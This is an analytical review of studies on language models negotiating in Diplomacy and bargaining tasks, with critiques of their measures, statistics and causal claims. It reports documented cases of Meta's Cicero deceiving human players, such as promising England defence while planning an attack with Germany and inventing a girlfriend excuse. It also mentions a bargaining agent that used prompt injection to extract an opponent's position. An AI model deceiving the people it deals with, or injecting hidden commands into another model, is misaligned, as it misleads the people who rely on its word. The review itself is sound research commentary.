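The comparison also measures how much players write more than how they negotiate. The count adds all eight tactics together, so a player who sends twice as many similar messages scores twice as high. Dividing by the number of years corrects for how long a player survived but not for how much they wrote, and the measure is labeled "message frequency" in the table's caption. Winners could use the same mix of tactics as losers and write more messages.

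Players with the same number of centres can also be in different positions. A player with five centres in the second year is probably growing and has allies to coordinate with, while one with five in the eighth year may have had nine and be losing one every autumn. Eventual winners are more likely to be in the first situation, and many of the losers they are compared with are in the second.

### Does talk bring centres, or do centres bring talk?

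People in these games chose how much to write and to whom, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A player who is about to take a province needs to arrange the attack and request support, so talk of moves partly reflects opportunities that already exist. Players in strong positions also attract more messages, as may have happened in the games that Jaidka and colleagues studied. Skill could also link talk to gains, if people who plan their moves carefully write their messages more carefully too.

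Li and colleagues prefer an explanation based on costly signalling, the idea that people believe signals that are hard to fake. They argue that detailed talk of moves is hard to fake and reveals the sender's plans, so it reliably signals cooperation. But in Diplomacy, a player can describe a plan in detail and then order something else. The lie has no consequences for the sender until the orders are revealed, and by then the recipient may already have acted on it.

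The stage of the game alone could produce some of the correlation. At the start, 12 of the centres are unowned. Players take most of these in the first few years, when nearly everyone gains centres and everyone is looking for allies. Later, players can gain centres only by taking them from each other. If people also write more in the opening, tactics and gains will be correlated even if no message changes an order. The regression equation has no term for the year or for the number of centres a player already holds.

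An exchange that Li and colleagues present as successful persuasion illustrates the problem. Turkey tells Italy that it will move this turn as if Italy were hostile, but has little reason to attack afterwards and still wants to work together. Italy proposes an alliance with "complete honesty and trust". Italy then moves its army from Bulgaria to Greece and sends its fleets west, and Turkey takes Bulgaria with support from its Black Sea fleet.

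Turkey got a province after a message that used reasoning and rapport. The message may have helped, but France was putting pressure on the players at the time, and Italy may have needed its fleets in the west anyway. The webDiplomacy records contain orders and messages but not what Italy planned before the conversation, so we can't tell whether Turkey changed Italy's mind.

### Cicero playing against itself

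Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding for themselves who talks. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. In each game, they let three randomly chosen powers send messages and kept the other four silent. The three talking powers followed one of these conditions, with 60 games for each:

- **Natural language:** Cicero sent its usual messages.
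- **Game actions only:** only messages about actions in the game got through.
- **Random messages:** Cicero's messages were replaced with ones from earlier Diplomacy games, matched by sender, recipient and year but unlikely to fit the board.

Each game stopped after 14 rounds of orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated how the final number of centres depended on the type of message and the power played. Neither kind of meaningful message was significantly better than random messages. The best condition, game actions only, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

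Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate from these figures that choosing the best power matters 14 times as much as choosing the best form of communication. The ratio is not very informative, because the effect of communication could be zero, or it could be 0.9 centres, a useful gain when the average power holds fewer than five. The experiment rules out a large benefit from meaningful messages but not a moderate one.

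Cicero did no worse in the game-actions condition, which removed most of the small talk. However, the messages went to other copies of Cicero, which chooses its moves mainly by strategic calculation. Such a player may be hard to influence with any message, however friendly, and people could respond differently.

### Turning negotiation on and off

In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on planning tasks and games. For Diplomacy, they divided the seven powers among two to five models. Each line-up played one game in silence and one with a negotiation phase before the orders. The table gives the total number of centres the tested model's powers held at the end of each game, first without negotiation and then with it.

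| Models in the game | Powers of the tested model | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did best without negotiation and did worse in all four line-ups once negotiation was allowed. The two other OpenAI models improved in three of the four. Yao and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models in the four-model game. With negotiation, o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, fell from 15 centres to 11, while DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16.

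Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupted o1's planning, but its orders give little support to this. In the four-model game, o1's success rate was higher with negotiation than without it, rising from 70 to 85 percent for moves and from 44 to 83 percent for attacks. It also issued fewer orders, with moves falling from 161 to 75 and attacks from 64 to 12. A confused planner would probably issue more orders that fail, so these figures look more like those of a smaller or more cautious power.

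Caution would fit the way o1 negotiates. In a separate game among six models, o1 sent about nine messages promoting peace for every one that provoked conflict, the highest ratio of the six. Its partners also accepted 67 percent of its proposals, compared with 37 percent for GPT-4o. A player who is good at arranging truces may end up with fewer people to attack. (A language model produced these labels. The main text names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the annotator, but an appendix names o1, which would mean that o1 assessed its own messages.)

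Negotiation may also have helped o1's opponents by letting them agree to combine against the strongest planner, which is hard to do without messages. That would explain why o1 lost centres with negotiation while weaker models tended to gain them. Both explanations are guesses, because each comparison rests on one game with negotiation and one without, and a single early betrayal could account for a difference of several centres.

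### Warmth and dominance in a bargaining competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covers far more games, though its agents bargained over deals instead of playing Diplomacy. The study's 253 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each faced all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, they haggled only over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord bargained with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues, so both sides could benefit by trading concessions.

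A separate model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. The instructions were written before the negotiations began, so an agent's success could not have caused its style, whereas in the webDiplomacy games it might have.

Warm agents did better in the scenarios with several issues. In the regression, agents rated 50 points higher on warmth earned about 130 more points in the negotiation. For comparison, an agent rated zero on both traits would earn about 1,200. Warmer agents earned more because they reached agreement more often. About 69 percent of these negotiations ended in a deal, and the extra 50 points of warmth raised the odds of a deal by roughly 40 percent.

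When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, the effect of warmth reversed. The same 50 points of warmth went with about 30 fewer points, while 50 points of dominance went with about 20 more. Warm agents may have conceded too much. They may also have rescued difficult negotiations that colder agents would have abandoned, and those deals would tend to have poor terms. In either case, studying only completed deals would make warmth look like a handicap, even though warm agents earned more overall. Controlling for message length could similarly understate the value of reassurance in Diplomacy, if reassurance helps partly by keeping the other player talking.

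The effects are small and do not appear in every scenario. Warmth and dominance together explain less than 1 percent of the variation in every outcome for which Vaccaro and colleagues report a figure. In the chair negotiation, neither trait significantly predicted how good a price an agent got, whether or not the analysis was limited to completed deals. According to the abstract, warm agents claim less value once they reach a deal and dominant agents claim more, but the tables support this only for the scenarios with several issues.

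The participants also wrote their own instructions, which differed in more than tone. One participant, whose entry was rated zero for both warmth and dominance, told the agent to be "the worst negotiator possible". Including that entry makes cold agents look worse for reasons unrelated to coldness. The entry that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in a message to make the other model reveal its bargaining position. In the best all-round entry, the agent had to analyse both sides' priorities and set a walk-away price before negotiating, and it reached a deal 81 percent of the time. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would need to vary only the tone of a single set of instructions.

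Agreements were also final in this competition, unlike in Diplomacy. Once two agents agreed on a rent or a salary, the negotiation ended and they received their points. A Diplomacy player who wins an ally through warmth still has to wait for the orders to see whether the ally keeps the agreement, and the ally may have agreed only to get close enough to attack.

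## Comparing model and human replies in the same position

A player who has just lost an ally writes differently from one who is dividing up Austria with an ally, so researchers have to put models and people in the same situation to compare them fairly. Li and colleagues did this with a matched-position test.

### How the test works

The procedure has six steps:

1. The researchers sampled 1,000 phases from the webDiplomacy games, including early, middle and late ones.
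2. For each phase, they filled in a prompt with the conversation between two powers, the most recent orders, and the location of the supply centres and units.
3. They assigned the model one of the two powers and had it write a single reply to the other's last message.
4. The model judge, Qwen3-8B, answered its eight yes-or-no questions about the model's text and the human player's.
5. The researchers counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and divided by the number of sentences.
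6. They averaged the results over all phases. This gave each speaker a profile of eight numbers, one for each tactic, and they measured how far each model's profile lay from the human one.

The comparison used three models: the chat and R1-distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which were also tried as judges, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. All three are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for larger or newer ones.

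Li and colleagues describe the prompt as asking for a balance between quick gains and lasting alliances. The printed version asks only for moves that help the model's position, now or later. It includes no instructions about relationships, message length, or writing like a human player. The test therefore measures how the models negotiate by default, which may differ from how they would negotiate if told to imitate people.

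The model also has less information than the human player had. It receives only one conversation, while the human could have been writing to five other powers at the same time. The model can only infer Austria's plans from the board, the orders and its partner's messages, whereas a person can report what Austria said in private. This could explain some of the difference in the information they share.

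### Two measures of style distance

Call the model's profile m and the human profile h. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between them:

Euclidean distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₈ − h₈)²]

The cosine distance compares only the proportions of the tactics:

cosine distance = 1 − (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + m₈h₈) / (|m| × |h|)

Here |m| is √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₈²), and |h| is calculated the same way from the human profile. On both measures, a smaller distance means the model is more human-like. A model whose eight scores are all exactly half the human ones has a cosine distance of 0 but a Euclidean distance above 0.

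Li and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much the distances depended on which phases they had sampled. They drew 1,000 new samples from the same phases, allowing a phase to appear more than once, and recalculated the distances each time. The spread of the results reflects the choice of phases, but not systematic errors by the judge or the choice of prompt, which are the same in every sample.

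Both distances ignore the pairing of model and human replies that the test was designed to create. Li and colleagues average each speaker's labels over all phases before comparing the speakers, so shuffling a model's replies among the 1,000 positions would leave its distance unchanged. Suppose people apologise in 40 phases, each time after breaking a promise, and a model apologises in 40 other phases for no reason. If the messages are equally long, the two get the same score for apologies. Matching the positions still helps, because it gives both speakers the same mix of openings, stalemates and hopeless positions. But the distance measures how often a model uses a tactic overall, so a model could score well without ever using the tactic when a person would.

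### Long replies look less human

Li and colleagues divide each reply's score by its number of sentences so that long replies don't score higher just because they have more room for tactics. But each label is a single yes or no regardless of length, so the division penalises long replies.

Suppose a person writes, "I'll support you into Sweden, since Russia can't hold it alone." This sentence contains a game move and a piece of reasoning, so it scores 1 for each. A model makes the same offer for the same reason but takes four sentences, so it scores 0.25 for each. If these are the only two tactics, the Euclidean distance is √(0.75² + 0.75²), or about 1.06 out of a maximum of 1.41. The cosine distance is 0, because both speakers use the two tactics in equal proportion.

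The problem remains even if the model uses a tactic in the same share of its sentences as people do. If both have a 30 percent chance of proposing a move in each sentence, one-sentence human messages will average 0.30. Four-sentence model replies will contain at least one proposal 76 percent of the time, and dividing that by the four sentences gives 0.19. For a tactic with a 2 percent chance per sentence, the two averages are almost the same. In this case, length distorts the scores of common tactics much more than those of rare ones.

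Cosine distance removes the effect of length only when length shrinks every tactic's average by the same proportion, but people write short messages for some purposes and long ones for others. Suppose a person proposes game moves in one-sentence messages half of the time and gives compliments in four-sentence messages the other half. The person averages 0.5 for game moves and 0.125 for compliments. A model that uses the same tactic as the person in every position, but always writes four sentences, averages 0.125 for both, so its cosine distance from the person is 0.14.

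The simplest control would be to ask the model for as many sentences as the person wrote in that position. Researchers could also have the judge label each sentence and then compare the share of sentences that use each tactic.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on social media in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They limited length by asking nine models for one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then compared these with users' actual replies. Word count was still among the most useful clues for telling the two apart on Bluesky and Reddit, so limiting the number of sentences may not be enough to control for length.

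It is hard to tell which models the length problem hurts most in the Diplomacy test. In the few examples that Li and colleagues print, people average 2.5 sentences per message, Llama about 2.3, the R1-distilled model 3.6 and Magistral 4.5. If these examples are typical, a penalty for long replies would hurt Magistral most, yet Magistral came closest to people.

But the human text may be longer than one message, because the formula uses one set of labels per speaker per phase, and a person can send several messages in a phase. If Li and colleagues pooled these messages, the human sentence counts would be high, and the model that writes the most would have an advantage. Whether they pooled them is unclear from their description.

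### Which tactics differed

Magistral's profile was the closest to the human one and the R1-distilled model's was the furthest, with Llama in between. Li and colleagues report the distances in charts and give no human baseline, so it's difficult to judge how large the gaps are. Measuring the distance between two random halves of the human phases would have shown how large a gap chance alone produces. The distance between winners and losers would also have been a useful comparison.

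The R1-distilled model differed most from people on game moves and shared information. It and Llama had smaller but persistent gaps on the social tactics. Li and colleagues conclude that all three models fall short on personal thoughts and reassurance, and that they therefore miss the subtler side of human negotiation. (Fine-tuning on human messages narrowed the overall distances, but gaps on these two tactics remained.)

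The evidence about these two tactics is weaker than it appears. The distance doesn't show direction, so a large gap on reassurance could mean that a model reassures too little or too much. The judge agreed with the experts least on personal thoughts, and it may miss reassurance in messages written by models. For example, the R1-distilled message with the mistaken tick for apology has no tick for reassurance. Yet it says, "I'm confident that with our combined efforts, we'll achieve our goals," and the annotators' instructions give "We'll crack this eventually" as an example of reassurance.

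Li and colleagues also compared word choice using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in preset categories. They grouped the categories under Aristotle's three headings. This time, ethos covers polite phrases and words about social ties, commitment and authority. The table gives the average rates for people and for the models before fine-tuning.

| Words | People | Llama | Magistral | R1-distilled Llama |
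|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | 0.317 | 0.455 | 0.505 | 0.630 |
| Logos | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Pathos | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.205 |

The caption mentions a swap between the values for the original and fine-tuned models, but it is unclear whether the printed columns are already correct. The two sets of values differ by less than 0.02 for every model and heading, so the comparison with people is much the same either way.

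All three models use far more ethos words than people do, and the R1-distilled model uses twice as many as people. It also uses slightly more emotional words than people do. Applying the Euclidean formula to the word rates under the three headings gives a distance from people of 0.15 for Llama, 0.20 for Magistral and 0.32 for the R1-distilled model. Magistral is closest to people when tactics are counted instead of words, but the R1-distilled model is furthest on both measures.

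### How the messages sound

The printed messages suggest why the models' ethos rates are so high. Most of the R1-distilled model's sentences are general enough to send to any ally in any year of the game. When it offers to support a move into Bulgaria, it adds that this "strategic step will strengthen our alliance". In other replies it expresses confidence in "our combined efforts" and looks forward to "our mutual objectives".

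The human messages are more specific and less concerned with the partnership. One player asks for help taking Budapest but admits that it is "only to my benefit for this turn" and invites the other player to ignore the request if they have a better option. Another replies with amusement, "I was surprised you even bothered to contact me". A third has given up on winning and wants revenge on England, writing that "as long as they die, I'm content".

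Li and colleagues describe the models as assertive, with little of the hedging, humour and candour that people show. This fits the R1-distilled model better than the others. Llama writes, "I was thinking of talking to Austria, but I'm not sure what he'll do", which a person could easily have written. Magistral turns down one offer to see how the board develops first. In the printed examples, its usual fault is sounding like the chair of a meeting, as when it plans to "finalize these moves and reassess after the next phase".

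Fluent plans can also be bad. In one message, Magistral promises to support a push into Venice "via the Aegean". The Aegean doesn't border Venice on the Diplomacy board, so a fleet there can't support an attack on Venice. The judge is given only the message, so it can label the promise as a game move but can't check whether the move is legal.

Some of the contrast comes from the task, because the models were instructed to negotiate, while people in a game also gossip, complain and discuss what went wrong. In one of the printed human messages, a player writes that western politics "seemed very screwy this game". An instruction to negotiate gives a model little reason to write anything similar.

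People and models also differ in tone outside Diplomacy, even when the prompt asks for imitation. Pagan and colleagues gave each model a description of the user whose reply it was to write. In their initial tests, a classifier could still tell the models' replies from human ones at least 85 percent of the time. Toxicity was among the best clues on all three platforms, and models and people also differed in their use of words for affection, optimism and positive emotion. The nine models tested included both Llama models from the Diplomacy test, so the R1-distilled model's problems with tone probably aren't specific to the game.

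### Does reasoning training make models less human-like?

Li and colleagues suggest that the R1-distilled model did badly because its training focused on reasoning about maths and code. They warn that relying on this kind of distillation (training one model on another's output) may make models less like people. Their evidence comes from one eight-billion-parameter model, and their best result counts against the claim because it came from Magistral, which is also a reasoning model.

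*Magistral* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that Mistral's researchers fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter chat model on worked answers from a larger reasoning model. They then trained it on maths and coding problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a reward. If such training generally made models negotiate less like people, it should have had that effect on Magistral too.

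Magistral could have ranked first even if reasoning training had made its replies less like human ones, because it has three times as many parameters as the Llama models and may have started closer to human replies. Mistral also kept 10 percent of general instruction data in the fine-tuning mix to preserve the model's other abilities. The ranking therefore doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless, but it gives no reason to think that such training explains the R1-distilled model's distance from human replies.

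Comparing the two Llama models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because they differ in everything their developers did after the base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built the distilled model from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the other model in the test had been through Meta's chat training.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 examples that covered more than maths and code. One example in the paper is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The distilled model therefore learned to imitate R1's prose as well as its reasoning, and the talk of mutual objectives may come from the prose.

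The social media test allows a more useful comparison because Pagan and colleagues also tested the base Llama model. Its replies were among the hardest to distinguish from human ones, while they describe DeepSeek-R1 as highly detectable, so DeepSeek's training seems to have made the model less human-like, at least on social media. The chat versions of the models were also easier to detect than the base versions, so the cause could be training a model to write like an assistant, with or without reasoning.

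Mistral's experiments could be used to separate these explanations. Mistral trained three versions of the 24-billion-parameter model: one with fine-tuning on reasoning examples, one with reinforcement learning, and one with both. Running the matched-position test on all three and on the original chat model would show the effect of each training step at a constant model size.

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off in simulated talks over regulations. Five agents bargained for up to 15 turns, and an authority settled any issue still open at the end. Three model families each played 45 runs with reasoning on, and none of these 135 runs ended in agreement, the same result as with reasoning off. This suggests that thinking for longer won't make a model's negotiations end more like people's, although Andric had no human players in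 the same scenarios and relied on agreement rates from other research. The experiment can't show how reasoning training affects style, because switching reasoning on only makes an already trained model think before it answers.

### What a single reply leaves out

In the same experiment, in a scenario about emergency power cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning used a wide variety of moves, softened its position in 93 percent of runs and never followed the same path twice. Its individual turns looked flexible, but all 15 runs ended without agreement. Andric points out that no test of single responses can detect this kind of failure, because it develops only over many turns. When agents kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in a deal.

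Diplomacy players also negotiate by choosing when to write. On webDiplomacy, a player can wait to hear from Russia before answering Turkey, or not answer at all. The matched-position test includes only phases in which the human player wrote something, and it requires the model to reply every time. It therefore can't show whether a model would stop writing before an attack, even though an imbalance in messages was one of the clearer signs of betrayal in the games Niculae and colleagues studied.

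The test also doesn't show whether a model would remember a betrayal. The prompt contains recent conversation and recent orders, so an attack from three years earlier in the game may be missing. The player who was surprised to be contacted also refers to something they said "in the beginning", which the prompt may omit too. If the models' replies show fewer grudges than people's, one reason may be that the prompts left out the earlier events.

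Finally, the models in this test never submitted orders. When the R1-distilled model writes that it will support a move into Bulgaria, it has no army with which to keep or break that promise. The human players did have to order their units afterwards, and some of their promises may have been lies. A model and a person could therefore get the same labels for a promise that only the person had a reason to break.

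## Models playing live against people: persuasion, promises and lies

Meta's Cicero has to submit orders after it talks, so researchers can compare its promises with its moves. In its first series of games against people, its opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. In the second, Wongkamjan and colleagues told opponents that a program was playing and recorded what each player planned before the talking started.

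### How Cicero writes a message

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a language model that writes the messages with a planner that chooses the moves. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a third as many as the smaller models in the matched-position test. After its general training on internet text, the team fine-tuned it on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 webDiplomacy games.

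The model learned to predict each human message from the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating. The rating ran from 1 to 5, and during play the team always set it to 5 so that Cicero would imitate better players, according to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

Training of this kind only teaches a model to sound like people, whether or not their plans are good. To make the messages serve a strategy, the team added another input, called an intent, which lists the moves that the sender and recipient will most likely make if the conversation ends with this message. The webDiplomacy logs don't record intents, so a second model inferred them. The team trained this model only on conversations in which a lie detector judged the player truthful about their orders. Otherwise, a message promising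 peace could have been paired with an attack, and Cicero would have learned to promise peace when it planned to attack.

During a game, Cicero produces a message in six steps:

1. The planner predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations, and keeps its predictions close to how people play.
2. It picks the best orders for Cicero, given those predictions.
3. It chooses moves for the recipient. From those that the recipient seems likely to make, it takes the ones that are best for Cicero.
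4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit both sets of moves.
5. Filters discard the bad candidates.
6. The planner starts again each time Cicero sends or receives a message. When the talking ends, Cicero plays its most recent orders.

In one demonstration, the team gave Cicero, playing England, different intents in the same position. Cicero asked France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" when the plan was to take Belgium by convoy, but offered support when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

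Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 positions. For a version of the model without access to the board or intents, 76 percent of messages were consistent with the planned moves and 62 percent with the board. For the full version, the figures were 93 and 87 percent. The experts judged only 37 percent of the full version's messages notably good by the standard of an average player.

The filters therefore had many bad messages to remove. One group of 16 classifiers caught 83 percent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter removed messages that made the planned moves seem less likely. It caught 65 percent of the messages it was meant to catch and discarded 24 percent of all messages. A third estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and removed the harmful ones, such as a message that warned a neighbour of an attack. Experts preferred the messages this filter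 accepted to the ones it rejected 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

### The league result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of talk per turn. The games ended after game year 1908, and players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of players who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

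Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's score as more than double the human average. This slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent and every point it gains comes from the other players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an even share of 14.3 percent, which is still a strong result over 40 games against people.

It is unclear whether Cicero's language helped, since the planner alone could explain the score. When Cicero later played copies of itself, meaningful messages gave it no clear advantage over random ones. The team also reports that Cicero passed as a person. Nobody wrote during a game that they suspected a bot, and only one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. But these players had little reason to look for a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues also suspect that time pressure helped Cicero pass, because people make odd mistakes too when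 they have five minutes to write to six others.

The team did not tell the players about the bot because they wanted a blind test and expected people to treat a known bot differently. Brown and colleagues recount that in the team's earlier experiments with silent games, some players had tried to work out which opponent was the bot so that they could attack it.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

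Bakhtin and colleagues write that the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the designers, making the stronger claim that Cicero is "designed to never intentionally backstab", though it sometimes "changes its mind". Posting as MetaAI_Official in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the team also said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

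Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, reject this account. They searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and found several cases that the designers had not reported. The 2023 preprint, *AI Deception*, describes four:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced.
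- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then attack.
- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

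The designers' defence works best for the second and third cases. Cicero makes a new plan after every message, and nothing in its design requires the new plan to keep earlier promises. So it can sign a non-aggression pact that matches its planned orders, then plan to break it one message later. Cicero's explanation to Russia sounds like a change of plan but doesn't prove there was one, because the same language model wrote the explanation, and plausible excuses are the kind of thing it learned to write from human messages.

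Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend is harder to defend and matters less. Intents contain only moves, so they don't limit what Cicero says about itself. A model trained on millions of human messages will produce the kinds of excuses people make.

The disagreement is sharpest over the North Sea. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. An undated LessWrong essay, *we need to talk about cicero*, finds it technically possible that Cicero dropped the plan before writing to England and took it up again afterwards, so that each message matched its plan at the time. But a person who changes plans in good faith also tells the people who depend on them. The essay itself calls this defence an absurd way to think about deception, and compares Cicero with someone who promises to share a flat after signing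 for another one.

The design also allows a simpler explanation. The intent behind a message to England contains French and English moves but no German ones, so a message can match its intent and still leave out the German attack. The third filter also removes messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, as a warning to England would. The consistency filter missed about a third of contradictory messages in testing, so it may have missed this one too. The planner's intents at the time would help to decide between these explanations, but neither side reports them.

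The two sides also define deception differently. Park and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not there is an intention to mislead. Cicero's designers deny only that it intended to mislead. Its messages could therefore be deceptive in the critics' sense even if each one matched its plan. But a few striking transcripts can't show that the deception was systematic, because that is a claim about frequency. Supporting it requires counting the promises Cicero kept and broke, and comparing its record with that of people playing the same games.

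### Twenty-four games with a known bot

Wongkamjan and colleagues made such a count. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 per game, and ran 24 games of about three hours each. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games usually ended after 14 rounds of moves.

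Besides playing, people entered their planned moves before the talking began in each turn and guessed which opponents were bots. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. For Cicero, the researchers logged the planner's intents as its initial plan. They had no equivalent of the true, false or neutral marks for the messages Cicero sent, so they can't say how often it lied in the sense they use for people.

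The players exchanged 27,665 messages. To compare these with the orders, the researchers built a parser that converts a sentence into a structured list of who will do what. They trained it on 8,878 human utterances that they had annotated, about half of which contained no move.

### Broken commitments and persuasion, defined

Suppose player i writes to player j. Let *a* be a move mentioned in the message, and let F and P be a player's final orders and the plan they recorded before talking. Then:

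Broken commitment by i = 1 if i said they would do *a* and *a* ∉ Fᵢ, otherwise 0

Successful persuasion by i = 1 if i suggested *a* to j, *a* ∈ Fⱼ and *a* ∉ Pⱼ, otherwise 0

Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment. The first measure adapts an idea from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which studied Diplomacy agents that negotiate through a fixed protocol instead of free conversation.

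The table applies both measures to England's proposal that the German fleet move to Sweden, once Germany has agreed to it.

| Germany's recorded plan | Germany's final order | Persuasion by England | Broken commitment by Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 1 | 0 |
| North Sea | Norway | 0 | 1 |
| North Sea | North Sea | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure accounts for what caused a move. In the first row, England gets the credit even if Germany went to Sweden because of a frightening message from Russia. In the last row, England gets none, even if Germany was about to abandon its plan and kept to it only because England promised support.

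The four kinds of conversation gave these results. The rates for lies are recalculated from the counts, for a reason explained below.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Successful share of persuasion attempts | Broken commitments | Marked as a lie by sender | Suspected by recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 21.1% | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 8.6% | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | n/a |
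| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 10.9% | 53 (0.76%) | n/a | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 7.0% | 77 (0.58%) | n/a | n/a |

### Twenty wins out of 24

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy. Copies of Cicero held 59 percent of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance and every game had one winner. Under those assumptions, the probability of winning 20 or more by luck is about 1 percent. Cicero was therefore probably the better player, but by less than its 20 wins suggest.

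Comparing people and Cicero playing the same power is more informative. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did as all seven powers. It averaged 7.9 as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, and 6.9 as Turkey, compared with 1.1. The two were nearly level as Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9. These averages come from few games. People played France 14 times but England only five.

A game with four Ciceros also differs from the league, where one Cicero faced six people. The copies plan the same way, so they may predict each other well and coordinate without saying much. The league is therefore better evidence of Cicero's strength against people.

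### Who persuades whom

People succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade people. Both figures use the same kind of recorded plan because the recipients were all human. People and Cicero attempted persuasion at the same rate, in around 8 percent of their messages.

A difference of this size needs a fair amount of data to establish. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of attempts needed on each side is:

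n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.109 and 0.211, the required sample is about 200 attempts per side. At one attempt in every 12 or 13 messages, that means 2,500 messages per side. The people in these games sent each other 2,276 messages, which would contain about 180 attempts, slightly too few. Cicero sent people 6,960 messages, which would contain about 560 attempts, enough to make up for the shortage. If every attempt were independent, the difference between the two rates would be about three standard errors, which is convincing.

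The attempts aren't independent, however, because two allies who trust each other will accept one suggestion after another, and all of those successes come from a single relationship. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per game and ρ measures how alike attempts in the same game are, from 0 to 1. With eight attempts per game and a ρ of 0.1, the required sample rises from 200 attempts to 340, or about 4,250 messages a side. In the audit, a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the difference to a little over two standard errors, and a ρ of 0.2 would bring it below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report ρ, so the difference is likely, but not certain, to be real.

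Its cause is less clear. People may argue better, but then they should also have persuaded Cicero more often than its own copies did. The two rates are close (8.6 and 7.0 percent), and the difference could easily be chance, although Cicero may just be hard for anyone to persuade. People may also have preferred to listen to other people. They knew that bots were present and were losing to them, so a human ally was the natural person to turn to, and they could have ignored equally good suggestions from Cicero.

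An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly labeling opponents as people or bots, whether or not the label is true. If Cicero's suggestions did better when players were told it was a person, the label would account for part of the gap.

### Promises, and a detector that is half right

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. They base the comparison on broken commitments, which the detector found in 1.5 percent of messages between people and 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people.

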